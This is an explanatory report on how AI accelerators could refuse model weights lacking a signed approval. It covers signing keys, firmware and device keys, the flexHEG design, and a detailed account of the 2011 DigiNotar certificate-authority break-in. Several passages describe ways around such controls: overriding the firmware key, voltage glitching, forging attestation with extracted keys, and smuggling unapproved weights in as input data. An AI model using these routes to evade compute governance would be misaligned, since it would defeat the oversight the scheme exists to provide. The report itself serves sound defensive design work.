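# Signing authority, key custody and revocation for certified AI model weights

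## How a chip would check that model weights are approved

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in files. Certified weights are those that an authority has examined and declared fit to run. Some proposals for governing AI would have AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, refuse any weights that lack this approval. The approval would take the form of a digital signature, which a chip can check without contacting the authority. The scheme would therefore depend on who holds the signing keys, how they guard them, and how they revoke an approval.

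No publicly documented accelerator today enforces a rule that only approved weights may run. Ideas about how one would work come from design papers for governable chips and from existing systems that rely on signatures, the largest of which secures the web. An approval would be a signed statement that a particular set of weights may run, usually with conditions and an expiry date. The signer is the organisation whose key makes approvals valid.

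### Hashes, signatures and trust anchors

The authority needs a way to identify one exact set of weights, and a file name is not enough because anyone can rename a file. It can instead use a cryptographic hash function, which computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a file of any length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so those 32 bytes can identify even a terabyte of weights.

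However, a hash does not show where a file came from. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, an essay about software packages, that a recorded hash shows only that the bytes have not changed since someone recorded it, not that they were the right bytes in the first place. An attacker who can replace both the weights and the published hash will pass the comparison.

A chip can check approval using digital signatures. A signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares freely, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A signing program combines the private key with the hash of a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Checking requires no secret, so a hostile owner who takes the chip apart and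 reads out the public key is no closer to forging an approval. A more promising attack is to replace the public key with another one, and much of the design effort goes into preventing that.

A certificate links a public key, which is only a number, to its owner. It is a signed statement that the key belongs to a given party, and an organisation that issues certificates is a certificate authority (CA). Certificates can form a chain. For example, a ministry's root key might sign a certificate for its licensing office's 2027 key, which signs the approvals. The ministry can then lock the root key away and replace the licensing office's key every year without changing any chip. Without the chain, a verifier knows only that some key signed the hash, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a primer on chips with protected, isolated regions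 (trusted execution environments, or TEEs).

Every chain of trust ends at a trust anchor, a key that nobody else certifies. The device accepts this key because the manufacturer installed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, describes one design that hardwires its public keys into read-only memory, where later software cannot overwrite them.

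### One approval, from signing to loading

Suppose a developer has finished a model with one terabyte of weights, and an authority has evaluated it and approved it to run for six months. The approval first has to list what it covers, so a program hashes every file and writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes software that already does this and explains why simpler methods work badly for models. Signing each file separately would let a user mix files from different signed models, while signing the whole package as a single unit would mean processing all of it again after a small edit to a configuration file.

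The authority then adds its conditions. A record might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Example | What the chip does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Name, version and manifest of hashes | Compares the hashes with ones it computes itself |
| Permitted uses | Running the model but not training it further; at most 512 chips | Enforces whatever part it can measure |
| Serial number | 2027-00418 | Looks for the number on a list of withdrawn approvals |
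| Issue date | 1 March 2027 | Refuses the weights before this date |
| Expiry date | 1 September 2027 | Refuses the weights after this date |
| Signer | Certificate for the licensing office's 2027 key | Follows the chain back to its trust anchor |

One signature has to cover both the manifest and the conditions. Otherwise someone could combine the conditions from a more permissive approval with other weights, or keep the same weights and extend the expiry date. The authority should also compute the hashes itself from the copy it evaluated. If it signs a manifest supplied by the developer, it could approve a different model from the one it evaluated.

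When an operator wants to run the model, the chip receives the weights, the manifest, the conditions, the signature and the certificates. It starts with the checks that take little computation. It follows the certificates back to its trust anchor, verifies the signature, and compares the dates with its clock, stopping if any check fails. Then it hashes the weights and compares the results with the manifest. It loads the model only if every hash matches. Otherwise it rejects the model, and the rejection looks the same whether the weights were forged or corrupted during download.

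The signature check needs very little hardware. In the design Ansari describes, the circuit that verifies signatures uses about 40,000 transistors, on a chip that may have 80 billion. Hashing the weights takes most of the time. A server core with dedicated instructions could plausibly compute SHA-256 at two gigabytes per second. At that rate, it would need a little over eight minutes to hash a terabyte of weights each time the model loads. A small security processor running at a twentieth of that speed would need almost three hours.

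More cores do not speed up a plain SHA-256 hash, because the function processes a file in 64-byte blocks and each step needs the result of the previous one. A tree of hashes removes that dependency. The terabyte is split into a million one-megabyte chunks, which are hashed independently. The chunk hashes are then hashed in pairs, and the results are paired and hashed again until one hash, the root, remains. This takes twenty rounds, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Changing any bit of any chunk changes the root, so the manifest needs to contain only the root. With 64 cores, hashing the chunks takes about eight seconds, and the pairing adds roughly 0.01 per cent to the work. Reading the files then becomes the slowest step, taking 100 seconds from drives that deliver ten gigabytes per second.

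The tree also helps when a model is too big for one accelerator. If the terabyte of weights is split across 16 accelerators, each holds 62.5 gigabytes, which one hashing core per accelerator can hash in about 31 seconds. To check a chunk against the signed root, a chip needs at most the 20 neighbouring hashes along the path up the tree (640 bytes), and it never has to read the weights on the other chips. The signing software that Red Hat describes already accepts sharded weight files, but in April 2025 Red Hat described hashing on the accelerators themselves, or across several machines, only as a possible later addition.

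Hashing is easy to get subtly wrong. Gloria Z warns that two significantly different models could share a hash, without anyone breaking the hash function, if the scheme leaves the order of the values vague or checks too early in the loading process. Checking early is tempting because operators often quantize a model as they load it, which means rounding its numbers to lower precision to save memory. Quantizing changes nearly every byte, so the hash of the file on disk no longer matches the weights the chip uses. The authority could sign each quantized version separately, which would require many more approvals. Or the chip could check the original file and do the rounding itself under protection, which would require trusting more code. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes the hash completely whether the adjustment is harmless or dangerous, so every fine-tuned variant would need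 its own approval.

A further problem, which has little to do with cryptography, concerns the line in the record about permitted uses. A chip can enforce a date, and perhaps a limit on the number of linked chips, but purposes are harder to enforce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model searching a computer system for vulnerabilities, where the hardware cannot tell whether the user intends to repair them or exploit them.

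The other problem is that a chip can't tell from the numbers alone whether they are weights. An operator could load a small approved model and then pass the weights of an unapproved one to the chip as if they were ordinary input data. The hardware therefore has to restrict what programs do with the numbers, as well as check files on arrival. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses a restricted programming framework in which developers can reach the hardware only through a limited set of commands. Applied to approvals, the command that loads weights would require a valid signature, and no other command would let a program use arbitrary data as weights. Developers would have to change how they work, which would probably be hardest for people experimenting with new kinds of model.

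### Approval keys, firmware keys and device keys

The check involves three kinds of key. The signer holds the approval key and uses it to sign approvals. The chip's manufacturer normally holds the firmware key and uses it to sign firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and manages its internal functions. Firmware includes whatever code performs the approval check. The manufacturer also fuses a unique device key into each chip. The chip uses this key for remote attestation, which means signing reports on what software or weights it has loaded so that a distant party can rely on them.

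Accelerators already contain firmware keys and device keys. Ansari, drawing on RAND research, reports that NVIDIA's H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, verifies signed firmware when it boots, and can produce attestation reports. Accelerators still lack both a trust anchor for approvals and code that acts on it.

The firmware key is the most powerful of the three because of the order in which a chip starts. Gloria Z explains that code in read-only memory runs first when the power comes on, and that it can verify the signature on the next stage, the firmware, before handing over control. Any approval check could take place only after that. If the holder of the firmware key signs a new version containing a different trust anchor for approvals, the read-only code will find a valid signature and start it. The chip will then reject every approval from the old signer and accept those from whoever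 owns the new anchor. The new firmware could also leave out the check altogether. The holder of the approval key can approve a dangerous model or withhold approval from a safe one, but cannot change how the chip checks approvals.

Petrie and Aarne treat the power to sign updates as a feature that needs controlling. Their sample code for accepting an update uses a list of authorised signers, and they note that an update may change that list or the logic that reads it. Their design can require several parties to sign each update, so that no key holder has this power alone.

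A manufacturer could instead put the approval anchor in read-only memory, where firmware could not change it but could still ignore it. To prevent that, the manufacturer would have to build the whole check into fixed circuitry, and then nobody could fix a flaw in the check or replace the anchor if the matching private key were stolen. Petrie and Aarne see the same problem with any permanent rule, because nobody can patch a vulnerability in it without the users' cooperation. Some party will therefore almost certainly hold a key that can override the approval key. If a government sets up an approving agency but leaves the firmware key with the manufacturer, the manufacturer can still override the agency's decisions.

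Old firmware with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, so chips with rollback protection reject any version numbered below a value stored in secure memory. Physical interference can also defeat the boot check on poorly defended devices. According to Petrie and Aarne, a well-timed disturbance of the voltage can make such a device accept an invalid signature.

Attackers with physical access have extracted device keys from commercial chips. A stolen key lets another machine pose as a compliant chip and sign false reports about what it is running, though it does not make a real chip accept unapproved weights. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that a signature made with a stolen key is as valid as any other, so the remote party cannot detect the fraud from the signature. Gloria Z points out that whoever can certify device keys,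 in practice the chip vendor, could also produce valid reports for chips that do not exist, without stealing a key.

### Model signing as it exists now

Developers can already sign model files and check the signatures with free software. On 4 April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends that users check signatures each time they use a model: when it reaches a public model library, when someone deploys it in an application, and when someone uses it to build another model.

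The signature format followed in June under the name OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as a list of files with their hashes, an optional section for annotations, and one signature over the whole manifest. In a Red Hat demonstration with an IBM language model, the user signs the model and verifies it, then deletes a single configuration file, and the next verification fails with a signature mismatch.

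Signers can use a bare key, a self-signed certificate, a company's own CA, or the free signing service Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes two features that an approval system might borrow. Certificates last just long enough to sign one model, and a transparency log keeps a public, append-only record of signing events. A company that watches the log can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name.

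NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the OpenSSF tool to check the signature. One listing with a "signed" badge is a 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

A valid signature there establishes that NVIDIA published those files and that nobody has altered them since. It does not show whether an official body evaluated the model, and NVIDIA does not claim that it does. OMS allows any signer, from a hobbyist to a ministry. The check also runs as ordinary software, so users can skip it and still run the weights. An authority could reuse the format and put its conditions in the annotations section, which was not yet supported in June 2025. The signing tools are thus close to ready for official approvals,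 but they still need a chip that runs only weights signed by a particular party.

A newer scheme, Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), comes closer to deciding whether a model may run. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE released it as a developer preview in September 2026. WCM lets a model's builder keep the weights encrypted until a customer's machine shows that it meets agreed conditions. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that a signature on a model helps establish which files a publisher signed, but a deployment also needs a decision about whether a particular machine may unlock those files now.

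In WCM, a key broker makes that decision. It sends the machine a single-use challenge, and the machine returns an attestation report bound to it. The broker checks the certificate chain, the signatures, the revocation status and the freshness of the evidence, and only then releases the decryption key, sealed so that no other machine can read it. The authorisation must be renewed regularly. The Agentic AI Foundation article reports that, in a local test, the broker released the key to a machine with the approved software measurement (a hash of the software the machine had loaded) and refused it to one with a changed measurement. The broker has to hold the approved manifest in advance, because valid signatures on a policy that arrives with the request don't show that the policy is authorised. A chip needs a trust anchor for the same reason.

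The evidence that WCM works on real hardware is limited. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. But according to Pogorelec, the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and the 91 public test cases skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs.

WCM also restricts only the customer, by withholding a decryption key to protect the owner's weights. A regulator's approval rule would have to bind the owner too, but the owner has the weights unencrypted and does not need the key. The hardware that runs the model therefore has to refuse unapproved weights.

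### The flexHEG design

Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that could do this, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in work commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A flexHEG device puts the AI chip and a small auxiliary computer, the guarantee processor, inside a sealed enclosure. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip, and it can inspect, encrypt or block that traffic according to rules in its firmware. If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the device's secrets, including the key the device uses to sign its reports, and can optionally blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The designers want the whole system to be open to inspection so that governments that distrust one another could all rely on it.

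Weight approval is only one of the rules that FlexHEG might enforce. Petrie and colleagues write more about limits on training compute, though they also describe authorising a model to run only on particular devices. Different parties could set the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states voting together. For an approval rule, the guarantee processor would hold the trust anchor, verify the signature and hash the weights as they arrived. Petrie and Aarne favour building the processor into the network card, and current cards handle up to 100 gigabytes per second, or a terabyte in ten seconds. Hashing weights at that rate would take the equivalent of 50 cores at two gigabytes per second each, so the device would need dedicated hashing circuits, or operators would have to accept slower loading.

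Nobody has built such a device. A prototype exists that measures power consumption in detail, but that is far from controlling what a chip runs. In April 2026, Ansari classed both flexHEG and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of flexHEG is feasible, but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and that very strong physical protection could take several years to achieve.

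Petrie and Aarne picture an outside research programme costing between $10 million and $100 million. Their estimates for its component projects add up to between 50 and 90 person-years, with some left open-ended. If the result fitted existing hardware easily, deployment could follow within two to four years. If chip designers had to build it in themselves, adding it to all the leading designs might take one to four years, and it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier use. On that total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, a manufacturer that started in January 2027 would finish between the autumn of 2030 and late 2034, well past the 2027 target that Petrie and Aarne set for their design. AI-assisted engineering may shorten the design work, but the wait for old chips to retire depends mostly on how fast buyers replace them.

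Even a finished device would not stop every attacker. Petrie and Aarne think nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Such attackers would still have to open the devices one at a time, whereas a stolen approval key or firmware key would work on every chip that trusts it.

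## The DigiNotar compromise of 2011

An intruder can misuse a signing key without stealing it. In July 2011 someone who had broken into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, used its equipment to sign at least 531 false certificates. In August an attacker used one of them to intercept Google traffic in Iran, and by 20 September the company was bankrupt. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the fullest account. It was written at Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August and that finished the investigation for the interior ministry.

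DigiNotar had started in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold certificates for websites, for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and for the Dutch government's online services. Browsers and operating systems included its root key among their trust anchors. A browser accepts certificates for almost any site from any CA it trusts, so most browsers would accept a DigiNotar certificate for google.com even though Google had never asked for one.

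### From a public web server to the signing servers

DigiNotar's signing servers had strong physical security. A visitor needed a door card, then had to get through a pair of interlocking doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad. The network was divided into 24 segments, and the servers that issued certificates sat in a protected one with no direct connection to the internet. But many of the firewall's 156 rules made exceptions for traffic between segments.

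On 17 June the intruder broke into two public web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws. A configuration file on one of them contained a password for a database in the office network, and the intruder used the database server to run programs on that network. The intruder then spent two weeks cracking passwords and scanning the network, and reached the segment with the certificate servers on 1 July. Fox-IT never fully established the route. Custom-made programs then carried remote-desktop sessions through a port normally used for encrypted web traffic, which let the intruder control the servers from outside.

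After Fox-IT's first week of work, Prins (2011) reported in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* that the certificate servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one administrator password gave access to all of them. Prins also reported that automated guessing could easily have found that password. Hoogstraaten and colleagues conclude that the intruder compromised all eight servers.

The intruder first tried to issue a certificate on 2 July and failed. The intruder spent the next week experimenting, crashed at least one program, and wrote scripts in a specialised language for certificate software. At 13:05 on 10 July one of the servers signed a false certificate for Google's domains. By midnight there were 283 false certificates, and another 124 on each of 18 and 20 July brought the known total to 531. They covered 53 names, among them Facebook, Skype, Microsoft's update service,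 the anonymity network Tor, the CIA and Mossad. Of these certificates, 187 carried the names of rival CAs' root certificates, though none of those that Fox-IT recovered had the attribute needed to sign further certificates.

### The keys stayed in the module

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without releasing it. Fox-IT does not report that the intruder extracted any of the keys, but the intruder still obtained signatures. Normally, a customer requested a certificate on DigiNotar's website. Staff checked the request, and a second person had to agree before they marked it as approved in a database. An employee at a separate workstation then sent it to a certificate server, which passed it to the HSM and got back a signature automatically.

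The HSM would sign only with an active key. To activate one, an authorised employee inserted a smartcard and typed a PIN. The certificate software could then keep using the key without a card or PIN for each signature. The two-person rule applied earlier, in the office software, and the HSM could not check whether it had been followed. An intruder who controlled a certificate server could therefore obtain signatures without any of the human steps, if someone had left the key active.

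Hoogstraaten and colleagues have good evidence that many keys were active. A CA regularly publishes a list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked, and it must sign each list with its key. The server logs recorded automatic signing of these lists for 62 of the CAs that DigiNotar hosted, each of which had its own key. The software could not have signed the lists unless those keys were active in the HSM. Even DigiNotar's root keys were signing lists this way, although root keys are rarely needed and a careful operator would normally keep them offline.

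A server that produced no automatic lists might still have had an active key at some point, because staff also activated keys for ordinary work and DigiNotar could not produce records of when they did. The HSM's own logs were no help because the device erased them whenever someone switched it off. The manufacturer had recommended sending them to a separate log server, but DigiNotar had not done so.

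Fox-IT concluded that the CA that issued certificates for card payments in shops was the only one that could not have issued false certificates, because its key was inactive. The intruder had full control of that CA's server and had installed password-cracking tools on it. The finding depends on DigiNotar's statement to Fox-IT that the key's smartcard had been in a vault throughout the break-in. The server's logs, which contain no activity between 17 June and 22 July, are consistent with that statement.

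Fox-IT did not determine whether the intruder had also used the HSM more directly. Some of the driver files that connect a server to the HSM had suspicious timestamps from the night of 2 July, but their contents matched the manufacturer's originals. The intruder might have changed them and put the originals back.

### Forty days before the public knew

DigiNotar found the first false certificates on 19 July, after staff repaired a routine test that looked for mismatches between the certificates its servers had issued and its administrative records. It revoked 128 certificates immediately, 129 more on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, and hired an outside security firm. On 28 July it learned that someone at an Iranian internet address had checked the status of a false certificate. By the end of the month its staff believed they had contained the incident, and they had not told the browser makers.

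Those three batches add up to 332, the number of false certificates that Fox-IT later recovered from the servers' databases, but the logs contained entries for 531. Comparing the two counts in July could have shown that 199 certificates were unaccounted for, and one of those 199 caused the harm.

To use a false certificate, an attacker also has to divert the victim's connection. When someone in Iran typed Google's address, the network sent the browser to the attacker's machine, which presented the false certificate. The browser followed the chain to DigiNotar's root, found it among its trust anchors, and showed a normal secure connection. The attacker could then read the traffic or collect the victim's password. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely diverted connections by planting false entries in the servers that translate website names into network addresses. Those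 entries expire after a while, which would fit the attack's pattern of peaks followed by sudden drops.

Large-scale interception with the false Google certificate began on 4 August, sixteen days after DigiNotar had found the first false certificates. It ended because Google's Chrome browser, independently of DigiNotar, made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites and blocked this one. On 28 August an Iranian user described the warning on a Google help forum. Germany's federal computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August. Browsers without the extra check would have accepted the false certificate. Most of the other 52 names on the intruder's certificates belonged to organisations whose sites had no such protection.

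### Why nobody could list every false certificate

DigiNotar could not revoke only the false certificates and keep the rest, because the intruder had made it impossible to identify them all. The intruder had administrator rights on the servers, which stored their logs on their own disks. Database records were missing, including the file that held the serial number of the Google certificate, which Fox-IT recovered from deleted data. One server's log had a gap of six and a half hours in the night after the first successful signatures. On another server, which issued the government's certificates, the logging software had been off for eight hours on 2 July.

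Poor record-keeping made revocation harder. A CA revokes a certificate by its serial number, but DigiNotar's logs recorded only the name on each certificate it signed. For 198 of the 531 false certificates, Fox-IT had a log entry but no serial number. It also had 236 serial numbers that could not be matched to any certificate. Some of these belonged to false certificates, while others may have come from software errors or abandoned requests.

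The findings for each server show how unevenly the evidence was spread:

| Server | Certificates on record | CAs signing revocation lists automatically | Known false certificates | Serial numbers with no matching certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 46,101 | 10 | 446 | 203 |
| Relation | 11,671 | 8 | 85 | 0 |
| Qualified (including government) | 23,621 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Root | 73 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
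| Taxi | 1,348 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Nova (Dutch bar association) | 37,868 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Test | 3,111 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| CCV (card payments) | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the fourth column are weak evidence, because a clean log does not rule out suspicious activity on a server whose logs the intruder could edit. Hoogstraaten and colleagues note that the intruder could have backed up the databases and log files, issued certificates, and then restored the backup, which would leave a clean log. The server for government certificates is hard to judge because its log files passed their integrity check and Prins found no proof of false government certificates, but it had two unexplained serial numbers.

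Even old certificates were suspect, because the software could possibly issue a new certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different public key. A list of bad serial numbers can't distinguish the two, and trusting everything dated before the break-in fails too, because the false copy would carry the old date. Fox-IT therefore concluded that every certificate from the affected CAs had to be revoked, which meant nearly all the unexpired certificates among the roughly 124,000 in the table. Piet Hein Donner, the interior minister, gave the same reasoning to the Tweede Kamer (2011), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. He said two per cent uncertainty had been enough for the government to conclude that the certificates were no longer reliable.

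### The status service

Browsers could check whether a certificate was still valid by sending its serial number to a status service that DigiNotar ran, which returned "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Under the technical standard, the normal response for a serial number the CA had no record of was "good". The service checked serial numbers against a list of revoked certificates and returned "good" for any that were not on it.

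The Google certificate was in none of DigiNotar's surviving records. Between 30 July and 29 August, DigiNotar's certificate status service answered "good" to 654,313 queries about it from 298,140 different internet addresses, about 95 per cent of them in Iran. Most of the others that Fox-IT sampled belonged to proxies and similar relays, which Iranian users could have used to hide their location. The number of victims is only roughly known, since a household or an office may share one address, one person may use several, and some older browsers never sent queries. Still, the logs of these queries are the main evidence of the attack's scale.

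On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule. The service now returned "revoked" for any serial number missing from the company's administrative records. In effect, this revoked every certificate that DigiNotar had no record of issuing, including ones that nobody had found. The change did not protect software that skipped the check, and it would not have caught a false certificate with a serial number copied from a genuine one, because a query contained only the serial number.

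### Distrust, and the Dutch request for delay

Browser makers acted before the investigation was complete. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar permanently from Firefox: the company had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were using them. Earlier that year an intruder had obtained false certificates from Comodo, another CA. The same boastful signature turned up in both break-ins, so the two CAs may well have faced the same attacker. Mozilla blocked only the false certificates in Comodo's case, because Comodo had detected and contained the problem and reported it at once.

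The Dutch government complicated the removal by asking Mozilla to exempt the state's certificates, which DigiNotar issued under a separate state root. The government's computer emergency team had judged them unaffected, and Mozilla agreed. On 2 September Fox-IT found that the intruder had breached the server that issued them. In the early hours of 3 September Donner announced that the state no longer trusted DigiNotar, and Mozilla withdrew the exemption. Mozilla had relied for a few days on an assurance from the party that most needed the certificates to keep working.

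The state also took over the running of DigiNotar, whose board appointed a director to act on the state's behalf. The government told the Tweede Kamer that this allowed an orderly move to other certificates. Security Management's *Geen zekerheid over veiligheid overheidssites* reported that the government kept its websites online in the meantime because taking them down would have been too disruptive. Donner advised visitors to be careful. DigiD, the system through which Dutch residents log in to public services, switched to another supplier on 6 September, according to a ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer, and some users may have seen security warnings before then.

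Microsoft had already removed two DigiNotar roots from its trust list on 29 August. It then prepared an update that would block all DigiNotar certificates in Windows. Forstrom (2011) announced in *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise* that Microsoft would hold the update back in the Netherlands for one week, at the explicit request of the Dutch government, to allow time for replacing certificates. Dutch users could still install it by hand. The known attack was aimed at Iran, so a week's delay was probably less dangerous in the Netherlands than it would have been there. But most Dutch users do not install updates by hand, so they were still relying on certificates that their own government had publicly said it no longer trusted.

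The disruption was modest. According to the cabinet, as reported by the Dutch IT magazine Computable, the Microsoft update caused problems only at the online service desks of a few municipalities. The introduction of an on-board computer for taxis was delayed by about six months. Replacing the certificates still took weeks. DigiNotar's government certificates were not all revoked until 28 September, and most of its other public certificates lasted until 1 November. The tax administration kept some in use after that, with extra security measures.

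On 14 September the Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court granted the petition the next day. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, blames the scale of the crisis on poor oversight, too little attention to security and risk, and the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage. The government's requests for an exemption and a delay reflect the lack of such a plan, since it made them because it had no replacement ready.

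### What carries over to a signer of model weights

A signer of weights could put its key in an excellent HSM and still repeat DigiNotar's mistake if the HSM signs whatever a connected server sends it. But its job would be much easier than DigiNotar's, because it would have far less to sign. An authority that approved 20 sets of weights a week would sign about a thousand approvals a year, so it could keep the activation card in a vault, as DigiNotar says it did with its card-payment key, and take it out for one signing session a week.

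With so few signatures, the signing machine need not be on a network. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend disconnecting vital systems from the internet as far as possible. A weights signer could do that easily, because the terabyte of weights never has to reach the signing machine. An officer could carry over the manifest and the conditions, perhaps a few kilobytes, and a colleague from the evaluation team could compare the hash on the screen with the one the team had computed. The two-person check would happen at the moment of signing, and an intruder in the office network could not skip it.

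This gets harder if every fine-tuned or quantized version of a model needs its own approval. The authority may then face thousands of requests a week and be tempted to leave the key active and automate the signing, as DigiNotar did.

A signer that rarely approves weights may still be tempted to keep its keys active, because it has to issue fresh revocation lists on a schedule, perhaps daily. At DigiNotar, this routine task was enough to keep the powerful keys active. The simplest remedy is a second key that chips accept only for revocation lists. An intruder who obtained it could publish a list that omitted a withdrawn approval, which would be serious, but could not approve new weights.

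The signer also needs a record of its approvals that its own signing machine cannot alter. Hoogstraaten and colleagues suggest sending logs through a one-way gateway, and a public transparency log would let outsiders check the record. The record should identify each approval by a hash of the whole signed statement, because an intruder could copy a serial number but could not make a different statement with the same hash. The complete list of hashes for a thousand approvals takes up 32 kilobytes, so a chip could store it and apply the rule that DigiNotar adopted on 1 September, refusing any approval that is not on the list even if the signature is valid.

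That rule works only if the chip's list is current. Browsers queried DigiNotar's status service constantly and got new software from their makers within days, but an AI chip in an isolated data centre may do neither. It would keep accepting a false approval until the approval expired, and the false Google certificate was valid for two years. The signer would also have no query logs for working out how many chips had used the approval.

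Another difference is that a false approval of model weights has no obvious victim to report it. The person who exposed the DigiNotar attack was one of its targets, and he had a browser designed to protect him and a forum where he could complain. A chip owner who runs forbidden weights under a false approval wants the chip to accept it, so the owner has no reason to report it and good reason to refuse an update that would revoke the signer's authority. A weights signer would therefore depend far more on its own records to discover a break-in, and such records failed at DigiNotar.

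Replacing a failed signer could also be harder. DigiNotar's customers could buy certificates from its competitors, and DigiD switched within days of the state's announcement. If chips accept approvals from only one authority, its customers have no alternative. Removing it would stop chips from loading any model until a new signer had issued new approvals and the chips had received its key. Companies and governments that depended on those models would have a stronger case for delaying the removal than the Dutch government had, and the intruder's approvals would keep working during the delay. An authority could shorten the delay by having a second signer's key built into the chips from the start, with approvals for the most important models already signed.

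## Detecting bad signatures and removing a failing signer

DigiNotar could harm Google's users because the web's original design let any CA issue certificates for any site, so a break-in at one CA put every site at risk. If browsers trust 100 CAs, and each independently has a one per cent chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A site owner could not avoid this risk by picking a careful CA, because an attacker could go to a careless one. The owner would not hear about the false certificate either, since the CA gave it only to the person who asked for it.

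Browser makers now require CAs to publish the certificates they issue, and they withdraw trust from CAs that keep breaking the rules.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency publishes certificates in public, append-only logs like Sigstore's, which several organisations operate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes it as a way to detect false certificates, since it cannot prevent a CA from issuing them. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested and ask the CA to revoke them.

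A log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, the kind of hash tree a chip could use to check a terabyte of weights in chunks. In a log with seven entries, numbered 0 to 6, the operator hashes each entry to get H0 to H6, then hashes the results in pairs. H0 and H1 give H01, H2 and H3 give H23, and H4 and H5 give H45. H6 has no partner, so it moves up a level and joins H45 to give H456. H01 and H23 give H0123, which joins H456 to give the root, which the operator signs.

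An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the operator sends H2, H01 and H456. The verifier hashes the entry to get H3, then combines it with H2 to get H23, with H01 to get H0123, and finally with H456. If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. As with chunks of weights, the proof for a log of N entries contains about log2 N hashes, or about 20 for a million entries.

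A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose someone saved the root, H0123, when the log had four entries. After three more are added, the operator sends H456, and the person checks that H0123 and H456 combine to give the new root. If they do, the first four entries have not changed. If the log had only three entries when the root was saved, the proof needs four hashes, because the old root was made from H01 and H2 and does not appear in the new tree. For a log of a million entries, a proof needs at most 21 hashes.

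CAs issue certificates in seconds, but waiting for a log to include one could have taken up to 24 hours, according to Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security. Log operators therefore return a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate soon. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome requires every certificate from a publicly trusted CA issued after 30 April 2018 to meet its logging rules. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* normally requires timestamps from two logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer, and the logs must be run by at least two different operators.

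A log operator can break its promise to publish a certificate. Hardenize, a web security company, points out that a CA and two log operators could collude to produce a certificate with valid timestamps that never appears in public, and that one government might be able to compel all three. Until 2022, Google guarded against this by requiring a timestamp from one of its own logs. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that Google dropped this rule after Chrome began checking, in March 2021, whether logs published the certificates they had timestamped.

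A dishonest operator could also keep two trees, showing the victim's browser one with a false certificate and everyone else one without it. Every proof from either tree would be valid. Laurie and colleagues concede that their protocol does not prevent this, so users have to trust each log to some extent. But the two trees have different roots, so people who compare the roots they received will discover the deception. Google's *Certificate Transparency* log policy says that Google tests whether logs are "append-only and consistent from every point of view".

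Chrome is now building a successor, Merkle Tree Certificates, in which logging is part of issuing a certificate. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, invited organisations to apply from July 2026 to co-sign test versions. Google plans for independent mirrors to co-sign the logs and for most certificates to last at most 47 days.

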